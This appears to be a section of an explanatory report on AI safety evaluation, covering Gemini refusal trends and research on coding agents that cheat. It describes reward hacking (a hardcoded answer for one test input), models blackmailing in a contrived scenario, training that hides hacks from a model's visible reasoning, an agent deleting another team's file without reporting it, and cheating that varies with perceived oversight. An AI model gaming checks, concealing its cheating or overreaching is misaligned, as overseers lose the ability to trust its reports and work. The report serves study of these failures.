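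The next four Flash models each refused slightly more harmless requests than the one before. Google DeepMind reported that the increase for 3.5 Flash came with fewer text violations, and its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) shows a smaller change of the same kind. Google had strengthened 3.6 Flash's safeguards against weapons and hacking requests and trained it to minimise refusals of beneficial ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) shows increases in both text violations and refusals. The increases in refusals across the four models add up to about 3 points, but this total is rough because Google continued to revise its tests.

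Averages can also hide a trade-off between languages. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), text violations fell slightly while multilingual violations rose by 5.4 points, roughly reversing their drop with 3.6 Flash. Google called this a slight regression, but it was larger than the 4.1-point rise in text violations that had drawn attention to 2.5 Flash.

Google continued to describe losses in its automated tests as overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. Specialist teams outside model development also tested each model by hand, and Google reported that each model's content safety was similar to or better than its predecessor's. For 3.6 Flash, Google placed these teams in its own Trust & Safety organisation.

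Refusal rules that are the same for everyone will always block some legitimate users. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on "trusted access", which means giving vetted users abilities that a developer withholds from the public. A security researcher and a criminal may send the same request, and knowing who sent it can allow a model to help the researcher without also helping the criminal. This approach suits specialist work better than ordinary conversation, since a parent asking about cleaning products is unlikely to apply for special access first.

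## Testing for cheating and tracing behaviour to a training stage

Content-safety scores measure the safety of what an agent writes. Once an agent can also edit files and run programs, its developers need to know whether it does what the user asked or only what will pass the checks on its work.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to speed up a program that counts the prime numbers below $n$. A timing script runs the program with $n$ = 1,000,000 and checks that the answer is 78,498. An honest agent writes a faster counting method. A cheating agent adds two lines at the top:

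```python
if n == 1000000:
    return 78498
```

The script now gets the right answer almost instantly, but the program is as slow as before for every other value of $n$. If the script's result were used as a verifiable reward, the cheat would score at least as high as the honest solution, and reinforcement learning would make it more common. A hidden test with another value of $n$ would expose this trick, but not every trick.

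Cheating in training may also lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Developers therefore want to know which training stage is responsible, so they know what to change.

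### Gemini with and without reinforcement learning

*SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, reports evidence against reinforcement learning as the source of the behaviour. Reinforcement learning had seemed the obvious source because it rewards whatever passes the check. The team applied only Gemini's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the production models, which Google released after further training.

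| Test | What the team measured |
|---|---|
| ODCV, a published benchmark | Whether an agent breaks constraints to reach a target |
| Dilemmas adapted from the auditing tool Petri | Wrong decisions, and signs that the model knows it is in a test |
| Refusal tests | Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, and unsafe replies to harmful ones |
| A coding task | Cheating when asked to speed up an algorithm |
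| 50,000 anonymised user prompts from AI Studio | Unwanted behaviour in the model's thinking or reply |

The coding task resembled the prime number example. The model worked in an isolated environment and could not edit the file containing the timing script. Another model judged whether it had cheated.

The SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" scores across the tests, which the team had not expected. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour comes from pre-training and SFT together, and that SFT is a good stage to intervene. On the coding task, training after SFT apparently did little to teach or remove cheating.

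The user prompts are weaker evidence than you would expect from their number, because the team believes many of the replies its judge models flagged were false alarms. Suppose a judge model flags 1 percent of the SFT-only model's replies, and four fifths of those are false alarms. If later training doubled the real rate from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, the flagged share would rise only to 1.2 percent, so the two models would still look similar.

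### Is Google's safety training just weak?

The team warned against applying the result to other companies' models and said it might not hold for future versions of Gemini. One reader suggested a different explanation, that Google's post-training team is "just bad at safety RL". The reader thought Gemini resembled Sydney, the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, more than Claude and GPT models do.

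That comparison is only an impression, but the objection is good. Google DeepMind lists reinforcement learning and human preference data in Gemini 3 Pro's post-training. If the safety rewards in that training are weak, SFT-only and production models will behave alike, even if stronger rewards could change their behaviour. Adding rule scores to Sparrow's reinforcement learning did reduce violations. The new result is therefore good evidence about how Google trained two models, but poor evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

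Readers also questioned whether the Petri dilemmas would detect the behaviours that reinforcement learning affects. Each dilemma is a single prompt, while Gemini's reinforcement learning includes multi-step tasks. A habit such as ignoring a restriction after several failed attempts might appear only in a long task.

Another reader asked how much of the behaviour was already there after pre-training. The comparison cannot answer this, since both versions had the same pre-training and both had SFT. The question is worth asking because *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that discussion of AI in the pre-training data affected how aligned a model was, and that post-training weakened this effect without removing it.

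### What a model inherits from its teacher

Attributing a behaviour to SFT can also be misleading if another model wrote the training examples. For example, an earlier Gemini might learn to cheat through reinforcement learning and then write coding examples for its successor. The successor could then learn to cheat during SFT, even though the behaviour began with reinforcement learning.

The interpretability team tested whether traits can pass from teacher to student in this way in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026. It studied three traits of SFT-only Gemini:

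- **Date confusion.** Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises recent documents.
- **Blackmail.** Gemini resorts to blackmail in a scenario that the team calls highly contrived.
- **Negative emotion.** Gemini expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

The team took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose SFT version showed none of these traits strongly. It trained copies of the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts, each time with responses from a different source. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated one set of responses, and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 generated one each. The fourth set was Olmo's original responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

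Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not with Olmo's original responses. Since the base model and prompts were the same, the difference came from the responses. Students of Kimi and GLM also tended to resemble their teachers. However, students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference. This suggests that it comes from something in Gemini's own SFT prompts or the responses to them, though the pre-trained model seems to contribute as well.

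These results make it plausible that SFT carries over what earlier models learned through reinforcement learning, but nobody has shown that Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired date confusion or blackmail that way. A more direct test would collect one teacher model's answers to the same prompts before and after its reinforcement learning, then train a separate student on each set. If only the student trained on the later answers cheated, the cheating would have come from the teacher's reinforcement learning.

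### Why deleting bad examples did not work

If SFT causes an unwanted behaviour, the natural remedy is to delete the examples that display it. Google DeepMind found that this often works surprisingly poorly. For date confusion, the team picked out the 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date, then varied what the student saw:

| Responses to the date prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Date confusion in the student |
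|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Yes |

The same pattern held for blackmail with 540 prompts that had led either model to role-play. The team thinks Gemini often blackmails because it tends to play along with fictional scenarios.

Deleting the date prompts leaves the student with no examples of how to treat a document from 2026, so it may carry over habits from the rest of Gemini's responses. Olmo's responses give it examples of different behaviour. Replacing bad examples may therefore work better than deleting them.

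The team considered seven explanations for the failure of filtering. One was subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated text written by a model that started from the same parameters. The results count against this explanation because Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash started from different parameters. Two others remain plausible. The filter may miss mild examples of the behaviour, or the student may infer from the remaining data what kind of assistant it is supposed to be and adopt that character's other traits.

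Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. The team used Gemini's responses for only 89 prompts, taken from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, where either model had refused, and used Olmo's responses for the rest. Blackmail still increased, even though those prompts made up less than 1 percent of the data. A filter designed to remove blackmail would not target refusals.

Olmo's low blackmail score may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of inclination, because the model almost never identified an opportunity for blackmail in its reasoning.

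The team also tried adding good behaviour before reinforcement learning. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, it trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing Gemini as having certain traits, then on artificial conversations in which Gemini displayed them. The conversations instilled the traits robustly, even in situations unlike those in training. A July 2026 post, *Why study alignment interventions on pre-RL checkpoints?*, concerns the same stage. Working on a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through training, lets researchers test a change without repeating the reinforcement learning, but they still need to check that the change survives that training.

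### The assessment of Gemini 4 Argon

Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon includes an alignment assessment with a section on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose, as in the prime number cheat. Overreach means doing more than the user authorised, such as deleting another team's files to free up disk space.

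Training on a model's thoughts as well as its answers can make cheating harder to find. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's analysis of a small training run that did this, separate from any production model. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent, while hacking-related words became 61 percent less frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its thinking rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

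If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent, from 100 to 126, those the model did not mention in its thinking would rise from about 11 to 46, and those it did mention would fall from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would conclude that cheating had declined. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so pressure on the thoughts probably caused the drop in mentions.

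This small run shows that reinforcement learning can change how a model cheats, a change that could be hidden if only overall cheating rates are compared. It does not show how often Argon itself cheats.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models from several developers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test and adds figures for other models.

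| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files that programmers reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team still needed and did not report the deletion. Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scorer as cheating.

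The margins of error are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its lead over Neon is uncertain, but uncertainty of that size cannot explain the result for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash also cheated far more than Hydrogen, Google's fast fourth-generation model for everyday tasks, which is probably a fairer comparison than Neon. Gray Swan's figures do not show which training stage made the difference. Finding out would require testing the models before reinforcement learning, and Google does not publish those versions.

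Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

### What a cheating rate depends on

Models with the same average cheating rate over 25 scenarios can behave very differently. A model that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the others would average 8 percent, the same as one that cheated in 8 percent of runs in every scenario. Avoiding those two scenarios would prevent cheating by the first model but not by the second. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios, since cheating every time in 15 would give an average of only 60 percent.

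The rate of cheating also depends on what the agents are told and what they see. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated, although they rarely did so when working alone. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. Testing single agents could therefore greatly underestimate cheating in a team.

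A model's beliefs about the check can also affect whether it cheats. *Why do models task game* (2026) reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's cheating depended on whether it believed anyone was overseeing it, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether partial success earned points. The post concludes that cheating by Gemini 3.5 Flash and two other models is not just an attempt to follow instructions. A developer could reduce cheating in a test by announcing a strict grader, but the model might cheat again where it expects a careless one.

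Finally, developers need a way to recognise cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that human inspectors and model judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. In the prime number example, a developer could leave a file of expected answers in the agent's folder and record whether the agent opens it. This gives a reliable count for the planted loophole, but not for cheats the developer did not anticipate. Efroni also varies how much the prompt reveals about the loophole, to test whether a general warning against cheating works on tricks it does not name.
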